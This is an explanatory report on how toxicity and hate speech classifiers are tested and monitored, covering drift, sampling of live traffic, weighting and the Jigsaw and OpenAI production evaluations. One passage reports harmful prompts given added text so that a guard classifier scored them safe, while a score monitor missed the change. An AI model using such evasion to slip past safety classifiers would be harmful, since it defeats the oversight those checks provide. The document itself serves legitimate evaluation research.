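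A model trained on many data sets can still do much worse on one it hasn't seen. When Edman and colleagues retrained their model without the data set used for each test, its average score over 17 tasks fell from 70.3 to 56.4. The score fell only from 92.8 to 88.8 on a task that involves deciding whether a tweet is offensive, but from 80.0 to 29.3 on a HatEval task about the target of the hate. Half of the hateful tweets in HatEval have the kind of target the model had to detect, compared with more than 80% in two other sets with a similar task, so training on other data could have misled the model.

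### Changes over time

*HALTT* (2026) summarises studies that consistently found that hate speech classifiers get much worse on texts written long before or after their training data. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested newer models for this on labelled Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 76 to 60. Most of the other models also got worse on hateful posts and better on non-hateful ones. The researchers suggested that the models rely on older meanings, for example reading "gammon" as ham when it has become a political insult.

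Most of GPT-4o's decline is more simply explained by a drop in the share of hateful posts, which lowers precision and therefore F1. That share fell from about half of the sample in 2017 to about 30% in 2022, judging by the scores of a small model that labeled every post non-hateful. GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 80% of hateful posts in both years, while its false positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%. If both rates had stayed the same, its F1 would still have fallen to about 64. Perspective's F1 for hateful posts varied between 35 and 51 with no steady trend.

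Rankings on four fixed benchmarks, including HateCheck, did not predict which models did best over the six years. The correlations were between −0.15 and −0.28, but with so few models the confidence intervals all included zero.

### Monitoring for drift

A company that runs a classifier cannot wait years to learn that its input has changed, and it rarely has fresh labels, but it can compare recent texts or scores with older ones. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested several monitors that do this on Civil Comments, using earlier comments as the reference and comments from 2017 as the new batch.

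Their overall measure counts short sequences of characters in each batch and calculates the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two sets of frequencies, $P$ and $Q$. It is based on the divergence

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i + Q_i}{2}.$$

Each half measures how far one batch is from the average of the two, and the distance is the square root of the total. It is 0 if the batches have identical frequencies and 1 if they have no sequences in common.

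A measure of this kind averages over all the text, so it can miss a serious change that affects one group. If comments are divided only into attacks on a group and everything else, and attacks double from 1% to 2% of comments, the distance is 0.035. DriftGuard raises an alarm at 0.30, and a completely new category would have to make up about 17% of the batch to reach that level. The signal is even weaker with character sequences, because an attack on a group consists mostly of the same sequences as any other English comment.

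The table shows results for five of the monitors. The last monitor measures the toxic comments that the classifier misses as a share of all comments.

| Monitor | Needs human labels | Change | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall text (Jensen-Shannon distance) | No | 0.0775 | 0.30 |
| Classifier's uncertainty | No | +0.0065 | 0.03 |
| Average toxicity score | No | −0.0007 | 0.03 |
| Identity-attack rate | Yes | +0.0325 | 0.005 |
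| Missed toxic comments | Yes | +0.0123 | 0.005 |

Xin and colleagues conclude that operators should monitor particular kinds of harm as well as an overall measure. The results support this, but they are less encouraging for a live service, because every monitor that raised an alarm depends on human labels. None of the monitors that a company could run immediately on unlabelled traffic raised one. The researchers suggest using delayed reviews or weaker signals instead, but they did not test either.

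The alarm levels also affected the outcome. When the researchers moved from Jigsaw's comments to DynaHate, a set of hate speech examples that people wrote to fool classifiers, the overall distance was 0.2796, which was below the alarm level. A lower level might have caught that change, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

The rise of 3.25 percentage points in identity attacks also doesn't describe the original comment stream, because the researchers sampled comments by year and label. Their figures imply that about half of the 2017 batch was toxic, compared with 8% of Civil Comments as a whole. If the reference batch had a similar share of toxic comments and all identity attacks are toxic, the rise in the full stream would be about half a percentage point.

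After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains the classifier on 800 recent examples, chosen mainly because they are likely to be misclassified. On DynaHate, this raised recall from 71% to 85%, but macro F1 only from 53.3 to 53.4. The published figures imply that the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged rose from about 63% to 71%, so much of the gain in recall came from flagging more texts overall, harmless ones included.

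*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor on the scores of four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The monitor compares the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores with that of an earlier reference sample and raises an alarm if the two differ enough. It detected 87% of the changes, which included paraphrased prompts and prompts in Singlish (Singapore's mix of English with other languages). But the reference prompts were harmless and the new ones mostly harmful, so any working classifier would have scored them differently. The result therefore does not show that the monitor can detect a loss of accuracy.

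A classifier can lose accuracy while its scores still look normal. Leong also tested 22 harmful prompts with added text that made one of the classifiers score them as safe. The monitor tracking that classifier's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, although 22 prompts are few for a monitor that checks 100 or more scores at a time. Ordinary variety in prompts also causes false alarms, which were 5.4 times as frequent on a mixture of harmless prompts from several sources as on the prompts used to set the monitor's alarm level.

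A classifier's confidence may not give much warning either. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on Civil Comments embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent each comment. They kept the classifier fixed and added noise to the embeddings to imitate an update of the language model. AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, the level of random guessing, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

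The researchers describe the noise as tiny, turning each embedding by about 1 degree, but their own formula for random noise gives about 30 degrees, because small errors add up across roughly 900 dimensions. They also acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently. The experiment therefore shows that confidence can stay high when a classifier fails, but not that routine updates cause such failures.

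### Which changes occur, and in what combinations

A well-controlled test can show that a change in the input causes errors, as the comparison of filler and repeated passages did for guard models. Like a template test, it cannot show how much those errors matter to a particular service, because the tester decides how often the change occurs. The same limit applies to testing for shifts in which groups people mention, as *WILDS* does by scoring each group separately.

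Changes that cause no errors separately can also cause them in combination. Suppose a classifier scores a toxic comment at 0.90, and misspelling it and mixing in a second language each lower the score's log-odds by 1.2. Either change alone brings the score down to 0.73, so a site with a threshold of 0.7 still catches the comment. If the effects add up, both changes together bring it down to 0.45, and the site misses the comment, an error that testing each change separately would not reveal.

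Testers could try combinations of changes, but the number grows quickly. Ten changes that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, most of which may never occur in the comments a site receives.

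## How a test set is drawn from live traffic

A sample of live traffic contains the changes that really occur, in their actual combinations and proportions. To turn such a sample into a test set, a company has to store some of its customers' texts, remove personal details, choose which texts to label, check the labels, and correct the results for how it chose the texts. A mistake at any of these steps can make a classifier look much better or worse than it is.

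### Permission to keep the texts

A company can only sample texts it keeps. According to Google's definition of the Perspective API, the service may store comments and their context "for debugging purposes" unless the customer sets the doNotStore flag. The customer, such as a newspaper or a games company, makes this choice, not the person who wrote the comment.

Jigsaw used stored comments to train and test models as well as for debugging. Lees and colleagues used 38 million records of labelled traffic for training and 1.3 million for testing. Jigsaw also included stored comments in the 4.6 billion messages it used to pretrain its models.

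Excluding customers who refuse storage can bias the sample. Suppose 60% of the traffic comes from customers who allow storage, and 1% of their texts are toxic, compared with 3% of the texts from everyone else. Overall prevalence is 1.8%, but a sample of the stored texts will give an estimate of about 1%. A larger sample would not help, because the missing texts have no chance of selection.

OpenAI's rules on customer data have become stricter since Markov and colleagues used its traffic in 2022. Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not used data sent to its API to train or improve its models unless the customer opts in. It retains nothing sent to the moderation endpoint. For most other endpoints, it keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. To repeat the 2022 work under these rules, a team would need data from customers who had opted in, and those customers may not be typical.

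### Removing personal details

Markov and colleagues masked any potential personal information before doing anything else with the texts. For privacy and legal reasons, they still did not release their production test set, and published a set of labelled public texts instead.

Masking can interfere with a test for identity bias. If it removes the name from "Mohammed should go back where he came from", raters lose the main clue that the sentence is ethnic abuse. The test can also miss any bias the name would trigger in the classifier, which receives unmasked text in use.

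### Choosing which texts to label

A company first has to decide whether to sample texts or views of them. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that Facebook and Instagram sample views, so a post that a thousand people see counts a thousand times. A service such as Perspective doesn't know how many people will read a comment it receives, so its samples describe the texts that customers send, which may differ from what the customers' users see.

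Random sampling gives every text the same chance of selection, but it finds few toxic ones. Markov and colleagues took a large random sample of masked production texts, scored all of it with their latest model, and then chose texts for labelling through three parallel streams:

- The random stream took texts regardless of score, so that part of the data still resembled the traffic.
- The high-score stream drew at random from the texts that scored above a threshold in a category such as hate or violence.
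- The uncertain-score stream took texts with scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least sure.

They then pooled the streams and used metadata, which the paper does not specify, to make the selection more varied. The sampling weight of each kind of text was proportional to the square root of its count. If there were 10,000 texts of one kind and 100 of another, the first kind would get ten times the weight of the second instead of a hundred times. They also changed the balance between streams as the traffic and their own priorities changed.

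The team tested the procedure with three rounds of selection. In each, it scored 500,000 production texts and chose about 2,000, either at random or with the three streams.

| Label | Random selection | Three streams |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Hateful and threatening | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| No undesired content | 96.57% | 59.54% |

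The three streams yielded about 18 times as many hateful texts for the same amount of labelling. But the figures from random sampling are rough, because 0.17% of the 6,000 texts drawn over three rounds of 2,000 is only about ten hateful texts. The true share could easily be anywhere from 0.08% to 0.31%.

Markov and colleagues designed this procedure to collect training data, where a high share of undesired texts helps. In a test set, the same selection distorts most measures unless the tester corrects for it.

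### Labelling and auditing

Labellers make mistakes, but when toxic texts are rare, measuring how often labellers agree with an expert auditor is a nearly useless check on their work. At the rate above, a labeller who marked every text as not hateful without reading it would agree with the auditor 99.83% of the time.

Markov and colleagues audited 20 texts in each category. Labellers had marked ten of them as undesired, and auditing these reveals harmless texts marked by mistake. The model had given the other ten a probability above 50% of being undesired, and auditing these reveals undesired texts that labellers missed. The team treated the auditor's labels as correct and calculated the labellers' F1 score against them.

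Suppose the auditor confirms eight of the first ten texts, all of which the labellers had marked as undesired. Among the ten high-scoring texts, the auditor finds six undesired. The labellers had marked four of those six and none of the other four. In total, the labellers marked 14 of the 20 texts, 12 of them correctly, and the auditor also marked 14. Precision and recall are both 12/14, so F1 is 0.86. The careless labeller in the example above would score zero.

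An audit of twenty texts is enough to identify a labeller who has misunderstood a category, but not to measure an error rate. If eight out of ten labels are confirmed, the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The audit also cannot find undesired texts that both the labellers and the model missed.

The team also periodically split its training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. It audited a random portion of the texts on which model and label disagreed. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, it had all the disputed texts relabelled. This is a sensible way to clean training data, but if a company used the classifier it was testing to clean the test set this way, the results would overstate the classifier's accuracy. Each correction would turn an apparent error into a correct answer, while wrong labels that matched the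 classifier's prediction would stay.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that uses a language model to label content, which cuts the cost per label by about 95%. Before Pinterest relies on the labels for a new policy, it compares them with the majority vote of three people. Afterwards, it still sends a random share of texts to human reviewers.

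For rare content, the labeller's false positives matter more than its misses. If $\pi$ is the true prevalence, $r$ the labeller's recall and $f$ its false positive rate, the measured prevalence is

$$\pi_L = r\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{\pi_L - f}{r - f}.$$

If the true prevalence is 0.1% and the labeller has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, and about half of the texts that the labeller marks are harmless. The second formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, recovers the true figure if the tester knows $r$ and $f$. But estimating a false positive rate of 0.1% takes thousands of carefully checked harmless texts.

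### Weighting the results

Because precision depends on prevalence, a test set with many toxic texts makes a classifier look more precise than it is in use. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, precision is 98.9% if half of the texts are toxic, but about 15% if only 0.2% are, which could be the case in live traffic. A tester who knows the prevalence can easily correct for this.

The correction is harder if the tester chose texts by their scores, because that also distorts recall and the false positive rate. Suppose a company's service receives a million messages, and its classifier flags the 10,000 that score above a threshold. The company then labels 500 flagged messages and 500 unflagged ones.

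| | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Labelled | 500 | 500 |
| Found toxic | 300 | 2 |
| Messages that each labelled one represents | 20 | 1,980 |
| Estimated toxic messages | 6,000 | 3,960 |

The classifier flagged 300 of the 302 toxic messages in the sample, which looks like a recall of 99%. But each low-scoring message in the sample stands for 1,980 others, so the classifier really missed an estimated 3,960 toxic messages. Its recall is 6,000 out of 9,960, or about 60%. In general, if $q_i$ is the probability that message $i$ enters the sample, $y_i$ is 1 for a toxic message and $\hat y_i$ is 1 for a flagged one,

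$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i\, \hat y_i}{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{q_i}.$$

The false positive rate changes even more. Without weights, it is 200 out of 698, or 29%. With weights, it is 0.4%.

The weighted recall is correct on average but very uncertain, because it depends on two messages. Finding two toxic messages among 500 is compatible with a true share between about 0.05% and 1.4%, so recall could be from roughly 30% to 93%. If one of the two messages were mislabelled and actually harmless, the estimate would rise from 60% to 75%.

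A simple random sample of 1,000 messages would estimate recall about as well. It would contain around ten toxic messages, six of them flagged, which gives a range for recall of 26% to 88%. From the 300 toxic messages in the high-scoring group, the company can estimate precision at about 56% to 64%, but it learns almost nothing about what the classifier misses. To estimate recall more precisely, it needs to label more low-scoring messages. If it labelled 5,000 and found 20 toxic ones, the range for recall would narrow to about 50% to 71%.

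Unweighted results can also rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose a new classifier catches 5,000 of the 6,000 toxic messages that the old one scored highly, and 3,500 of the 3,960 that the old one missed. Its recall is 85%, compared with 60% for the old classifier. But on the labelled sample, its unweighted recall would be about 83%, compared with 99% for the old one, because the old classifier's scores determined which messages were sampled.

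Weighting the test set requires a record of every way each text could have been selected. If one stream randomly samples 0.1% of all messages and another samples 10% of those scoring above a threshold, a high-scoring message has a 10.09% chance of selection through at least one stream, so it counts for about ten messages. A low-scoring message can enter only through the random stream, so it counts for 1,000. Without that stream, low-scoring messages could not be selected at all, and weighting could not correct for their absence.

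Pinterest bases each post's chance of selection on its number of views multiplied by a risk score from another model. It adds a small constant to the score so that every post can be selected. In production, this weighting raised the share of violating posts in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy.

Relying too heavily on the scores can make the estimates less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval for prevalence by about 46% compared with sampling by views alone. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. The sample then contained very few low-scoring posts, each with a very large weight.

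Jigsaw's multilingual test set contained roughly equal amounts of text in each of its 12 languages, although English accounted for a large part of Perspective's use. An average over the set therefore weights each language about equally, rather than by its share of requests. Jigsaw had also translated texts from the traffic into several languages, and these translations may lack the slang and spellings that people use when they write in those languages.

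### Renewing the test set

Pinterest draws a new sample every day. To detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence, it labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day for each policy, which would be impractical with human labellers alone. Meta, which describes using human labellers, sometimes finds too few violations to estimate prevalence and reports only an upper limit, such as 0.04% for terrorist propaganda. A random sample of 7,500 views with no violations would support that limit.

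The model that guides the sampling also becomes less accurate over time. When Dobi and colleagues made its scores much less accurate in their simulation, the prevalence estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value because weighting corrects for poor scores, but the confidence interval widened by 63%.

Renewing a test set makes it harder to compare classifiers over time. To tell whether this year's classifier is better than last year's, a company needs to run both on the same texts, but privacy rules may require it to delete the old ones. Pinterest limits how long it keeps its samples. Jigsaw has the opposite problem because it will get no new traffic from Perspective to update its test set once the service closes.

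### What a test for bias costs

Testing for identity bias requires enough texts about each group as well as enough toxic texts. If 0.17% of messages are hateful and 5% of those name a particular group, then 85 messages in a million are hateful and name the group. To collect 200 of them by random sampling, a company would have to label about 2.4 million messages. Because the 0.17% is uncertain, the number could be from 1.3 million to 5 million.

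Even 200 examples per group allow only a rough comparison. If a classifier catches about 80% of attacks on each of two groups, a measured gap of up to eight percentage points could be due to chance.

Selecting texts by classifier score would reduce the labelling. If 3.09% of the selected texts are hateful and the same 5% of those name the group, finding 200 examples would take about 130,000 labels. But most of those examples would be texts the classifier already scores highly, so the recall estimate for the group would again depend on a few low-scoring texts with large weights.

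Searching the traffic for the group's name before labelling reduces the number of labels needed. If 0.5% of all messages contain the name, about 1.7% of those are hateful, and finding 200 hateful examples takes around 12,000 labels. The search would miss attacks that refer to the group in other ways, which are probably the ones the classifier is most likely to miss. It would not work for bias against a dialect, because there is no single word to search for.

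False positives require less labeling to measure than missed attacks, because harmless mentions of a group are much more common. To distinguish a false positive rate of 1% for one group from 2% for another, a company needs about 2,300 harmless texts for each. It could find these by searching for the groups' names, and would have to label only slightly more than that number. A company with a limited budget can therefore test whether its classifier wrongly flags people who mention a group, but testing whether the classifier protects that group from abuse is much harder.

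### Estimating performance from fewer labels

One way to get more information from each label is to divide texts into more than two bands by score. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) did this to test a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages, which are rare in the bank's records. It took 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands and weighted the results. The spread of its recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. This method works well if the texts that a classifier misses mostly have middling scores. More bands help little if the classifier fails to recognise a new insult at all, because the missed texts are then scattered among the lowest scores.

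*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines such bands with a higher chance of selecting texts or records that the classifier probably got wrong. On a proprietary data set where the classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time, 500 labels chosen this way estimated the error rate as precisely as about 3,200 random ones. The gain is not guaranteed, and on a small set of breast cancer records, selecting by score without bands did slightly worse than random sampling.

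Prediction-powered inference uses a machine's labels for a large number of texts and corrects them with a small number of human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} g(x) + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \big(z - \lambda g(x)\big),$$

where $g(x)$ is the machine's label for a text, $z$ is the human label, and $U$ and $L$ are the numbers of texts without and with human labels. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the machine. At zero, it uses the human labels alone.

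For example, a language model might label 1.5% of 100,000 messages toxic. On another 1,000 random messages, it labels 1.4% toxic and human raters label 1.0% toxic. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 1.5% minus the excess of 0.4 percentage points, or 1.1%. The estimate is right on average even if the language model is biased, because the human labels measure that bias. But *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that uninformative machine labels leave the number of human labels needed unchanged.

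In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) extended this approach to comparisons between two groups. Their method chooses which items to label to make the comparison as precise as possible, which generally means labelling more of the smaller group. When they compared how common an enlarged heart was in X-ray patients above and below the age of 40, the method matched the precision of nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels. The same method could compare a classifier's error rates for two groups of comments, but even a threefold reduction from 2.4 million labels would leave 800,000 to collect.

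Methods that rely on stronger assumptions reduce the need for labelling the most. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) used the scores of several classifiers to infer how likely each unlabelled text was to be toxic. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, their estimates had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the labels alone, averaged over five tasks that included Civil Comments. The improvement was smallest for AUPRC, where the average error was still 8.5 percentage points. In hospital data, the method also improved estimates for separate patient groups.

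These results may not carry over to live traffic. At a prevalence of 0.17%, 1,000 unlabelled texts would contain about two hateful ones, too few to show how classifiers score hateful texts. Classifiers trained on similar data may also share an identity bias. If they all give high scores to harmless comments containing the word "gay", Shanmugam and colleagues' method could infer that those comments are toxic and count the classifiers as correct for flagging them.

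## What tests on live traffic have found

In 2022, Jigsaw and OpenAI each reported how their classifiers did on labelled texts from their own customers. Jigsaw's Perspective is about to close and OpenAI has replaced the model it described, but the reports remain useful because each company compared several models on the same traffic.

### Jigsaw's test in 12 languages

Lees and colleagues called their labelled traffic Production-Multilingual and treated it as the most important measure for choosing between models. The 38 million training records covered 18 languages, with far more English than any other language. The 1.3 million test records covered English and 11 other languages, most of which had no Perspective model good enough to deploy.

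The main baseline for UTC was a multilingual BERT that Jigsaw had pretrained on its own collection of comments, with a vocabulary of 200,000 word pieces drawn from them. Every model in the table was then trained further on the same labelled traffic. The figures are AUCs.

| Language | Jigsaw's BERT | mT5-base | UTC, smaller | UTC, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.982 | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
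| Chinese | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.974 |
| Czech | 0.881 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.934 |
| Portuguese | 0.878 | 0.850 | 0.864 | 0.888 |
| Korean | 0.855 | 0.874 | 0.938 | 0.916 |
| Polish | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.892 | 0.896 |
| Dutch | 0.842 | 0.934 | 0.940 | 0.947 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.832 | 0.967 | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| Indonesian | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| Russian | 0.803 | 0.888 | 0.896 | 0.907 |
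| Arabic | 0.762 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.908 |
| Japanese | 0.649 | 0.887 | 0.867 | 0.896 |
| Average | 0.840 | 0.906 | 0.910 | 0.919 |

A developer who tested only in English would have chosen BERT. Given pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic comment, BERT scored the non-toxic comment as more toxic in 1.8% of English pairs and 35% of Japanese pairs. The larger UTC model did better than BERT in all 11 non-English languages, though by 0.01 or less in Indonesian and Portuguese.

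The average in the bottom row gives Japanese the same weight as English. UTC led BERT by an average of 0.087 in the other 11 languages, while BERT led by 0.005 in English, so BERT would have the higher average if English made up more than about 95% of the weight, which is plausible for a service used mostly in English. An average weighted by requests could therefore have slightly favoured BERT and hidden its failure in Japanese.

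The larger UTC model and BERT scored much closer together on a public test set from Jigsaw's 2020 Kaggle competition, which contains comments in languages such as Spanish, French and Turkish. UTC scored 0.937 and misordered 6% of pairs, while BERT scored 0.910 and misordered 9%. On the production set, UTC misordered 8% and BERT 16%. The order of the other two models also changed, with mT5-base slightly ahead of the smaller UTC model on the competition data and slightly behind it on the production traffic.

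Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of languages. The competition had no Japanese, Arabic, Dutch or romanized Hindi, the four languages in which BERT trailed UTC by the most. The comparison therefore supports testing in the languages a service will receive more strongly than it supports the claim that live texts are harder to classify than public ones.

### How UTC reads text

Most language models split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. An unusual spelling such as "1d10t" then breaks into pieces that the model has rarely seen together. UTC instead takes bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Japanese character usually three. The model turns each byte into a list of numbers, then forms blocks of one to four bytes around each position $i$. It gives every block size $b$ a weight $P_{b,i}$, with the weights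 at each position adding up to 1, and combines the blocks' representations $X_{b,i}$:

$$\hat X_i = \sum_{b=1}^{4} P_{b,i}\, X_{b,i}$$

Training sets the weights, so the model learns which groups of bytes are useful units and doesn't need a list of words. It then averages neighbouring positions, which halves the sequence length and makes the model fast enough for a live service.

Byte input does not fully explain the result, because mT5-base, which has a fixed vocabulary, nearly matched the smaller UTC model on average and beat it in Japanese. mT5-base is 2.7 times as large as UTC, so bytes may have let Jigsaw get similar accuracy from a smaller model. BERT's trouble with Japanese more likely came from its pretraining, which used only Jigsaw's comments. mT5's pretraining used mC4, a collection of web text in more than 100 languages, and UTC's used an equal mixture of mC4 and the comments.

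### Weighing Jigsaw's figures

The Japanese scores may not reflect how well the models handle comments originally written in Japanese. Many of the Japanese test texts were probably translations, because Perspective did not support Japanese at the time and customers had little reason to send it. Lees and colleagues did not say how much of each test set was translated. The training data also included translations, which would have made such texts familiar to the models, so accuracy on comments originally written in Japanese could easily be lower than 0.896 suggests.

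Customers who opted out of storage are missing from the data, which could shift the results in either direction. Lees and colleagues also did not say whether the training and test data include texts from the same customers and weeks. If they do, the test measures how well a model handles text similar to its training data, and the model could do worse on next year's slang or a new customer's texts.

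Each language has about 108,000 test texts, so random variation in which texts were chosen cannot explain BERT's large deficits. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because the table has only one figure per model. A smaller version of mT5 did about as well as mT5-base in most languages but scored 0.726 in Dutch, where every other model scored at least 0.842. A single poor training run could produce such a low score.

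Separate AUCs for each language, like those for identity groups, also do not reveal a fault that raises all of a language's scores. Such a fault matters to any customer who uses one threshold for all languages. *Toxic Bias* later reported one in Perspective's German scores. German was not among the 12 test languages, but its AUC would not have revealed the problem.

Nobody outside Jigsaw can rerun the test, because the data set is private. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions, annotation guidelines and remaining score distributions before the service closes. Even if Jigsaw agreed, outsiders would need the labelled traffic to reproduce the 0.919 result.

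### Perspective after the test

Jigsaw began using the larger UTC model for ten new languages on 9 December 2021. It had rejected earlier candidates because they were too inaccurate, did badly on bias tests or were too slow. When Lees and colleagues wrote their paper, requests in the new languages averaged about 15 a second, or 1.3 million a day. This was roughly 0.3% of the 500 million daily requests that Perspective had reported a year before.

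English customers stayed on the older model, which had an AUC of 0.974 on the production set, but could try UTC as an experimental option. Jigsaw planned to move the remaining languages to UTC over time. Jigsaw's publication list, *Research*, describes UTC's design as the one used in Perspective.

In its closure notice, Jigsaw gives as a reason that AI capabilities have evolved and fewer customers want a standalone tool for this task. It offers no direct help with moving to another service.

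### What OpenAI gained from labelled traffic

Markov and colleagues measured how much a classifier improves when its training data comes closer to the traffic it will face. They trained the same kind of model on three collections, each of which contained the one before:

- The public collection had about 90,000 texts from academic data sets and the web.
- The second added 69,000 synthetic examples, which the team had curated to correct the model's weaknesses.
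- The third added 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's production traffic.

They trained each model three times and averaged its AUPRC on a validation set of production texts.

| Category | Public data | Synthetic examples added | Labelled traffic added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hateful | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
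| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful and threatening | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

A model trained on public data could barely detect self-harm content, and adding synthetic examples helped little. Adding labelled traffic raised its AUPRC sevenfold. Traffic also helped more than synthetic examples in every other category except sexual content involving minors. There were fewer traffic examples than synthetic ones, so the amount of data cannot explain the gain.

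Part of the reason is that OpenAI's traffic contained long prompts with worked examples, which are rare in tweets and Wikipedia comments. For example, a developer who wants a model to sort complaints might paste in five complaints, one of them abusive, with the right answer for each.

Testers at OpenAI found that the model gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" sign, probably because many of its hateful training examples were short tweets from academic data sets. The sign marks hashtags on Twitter, but in prompts it often marks a heading or a code comment, so an association that did little harm on tweets could cause false alarms in OpenAI's traffic.

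Differences between OpenAI's policy and the definitions behind some public labels probably also contributed, but the experiment does not separate this effect from that of the texts.

The gains are reported to three decimal places, but they are less certain than that. In a related experiment, OpenAI used a validation set of about 5,500 production texts, and Markov and colleagues did not say how they chose them. At the rates found by random sampling, a set of that size would contain about nine hateful texts and five about self-harm, far too few for a stable AUPRC. Selecting texts to include more undesired content would make the estimates steadier, but they would then overstate performance on ordinary traffic.

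### Adapting to traffic without labels

At the start of the project, OpenAI had plenty of traffic but no labels for it. Domain adversarial training can use unlabelled texts like these. It adds a second network, called a critic, that is trained to distinguish public texts from production texts. The classifier learns to represent texts so that the critic has difficulty distinguishing them, which is meant to help what it learns from labelled public texts carry over to production.

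Let $f_z(x)$ be the model's internal representation of a text $x$, and let $f_d$ be the critic, which turns that representation into one number. For public texts $D_s$ and production texts $D_t$, the critic's measure of the difference is

$$L_d = \left|\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_s} f_d(f_z(x)) - \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_t} f_d(f_z(x)) \,\right|.$$

The critic tries to make this difference as large as possible, while the rest of the model tries to keep both the difference and its ordinary classification loss $L_c$ small:

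$$\min_{\theta_z,\, \theta_c} \left\{ L_c + \lambda \max_{\theta_d} L_d \right\}$$

Here $\theta_z$, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_d$ are the parameters of the representation, the classifier and the critic. OpenAI set $\lambda$ to 0.01, so the classification loss was weighted more heavily. It also kept each of the critic's parameters between −0.01 and 0.01, because otherwise the critic could increase the difference without limit just by producing larger numbers.

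Markov and colleagues gave the adapted models another 100,000 production texts without labels. The table shows the change in AUPRC relative to ordinary training on the same labelled data.

| Category | Public data | Synthetic examples added | Labelled traffic added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | +0.032 | +0.019 | −0.004 |
| Hateful | +0.074 | −0.075 | −0.025 |
| Violence | +0.039 | −0.001 | −0.007 |
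| Harassment | +0.111 | +0.030 | +0.029 |
| Self-harm | +0.218 | +0.210 | +0.011 |
| Sexual content involving minors | +0.167 | −0.002 | +0.025 |
| Hateful and threatening | +0.250 | +0.007 | +0.003 |
| Graphic violence | +0.288 | +0.414 | +0.090 |

The method helped in every category when the only labels came from public data. Once OpenAI also had labels for live traffic, the method made little difference, except for graphic violence, and slightly lowered the results for sexual, hateful and violent content. Markov and colleagues suspected that the model could not find a representation that worked very well for both public data and live traffic.

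A difference in prevalence could cause this. If 30% of the public texts are hateful, compared with 0.17% of the traffic, a representation that cleanly separates hateful from harmless texts will have very different averages in the two collections, and the critic will detect the difference. The model can prevent this only by blurring the distinction it is supposed to learn.

Adapted models also gained almost nothing from the synthetic examples. Their average AUPRC over the eight categories was 0.53 with or without the examples, and for hateful content it fell from 0.491 to 0.476 when the examples were added. Labelled traffic still raised the average to 0.73. Unlabelled traffic was a useful stopgap for OpenAI but could not replace the 60,000 labels.

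### Identity errors found by hand

An earlier version of OpenAI's model classified the words "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Later, testers looking for weaknesses before a release found that words such as "black" raised the scores for both hate and violence. The model reacted both to "I hate black cats!" and to the same sentence about people.

To find such errors more systematically, OpenAI deleted words from training texts one at a time for as long as the model's score stayed at 0.8 or above, leaving the words that kept the score high. This shortened the texts from an average of 722 characters to 16. OpenAI compared the remaining words with keyword lists and the outputs of other companies' classifiers, and concluded that about 97% were truly unsafe. That check is weak for identity terms because another classifier may have the same bias; early versions of Perspective, for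 example, would have flagged "gay" as toxic.

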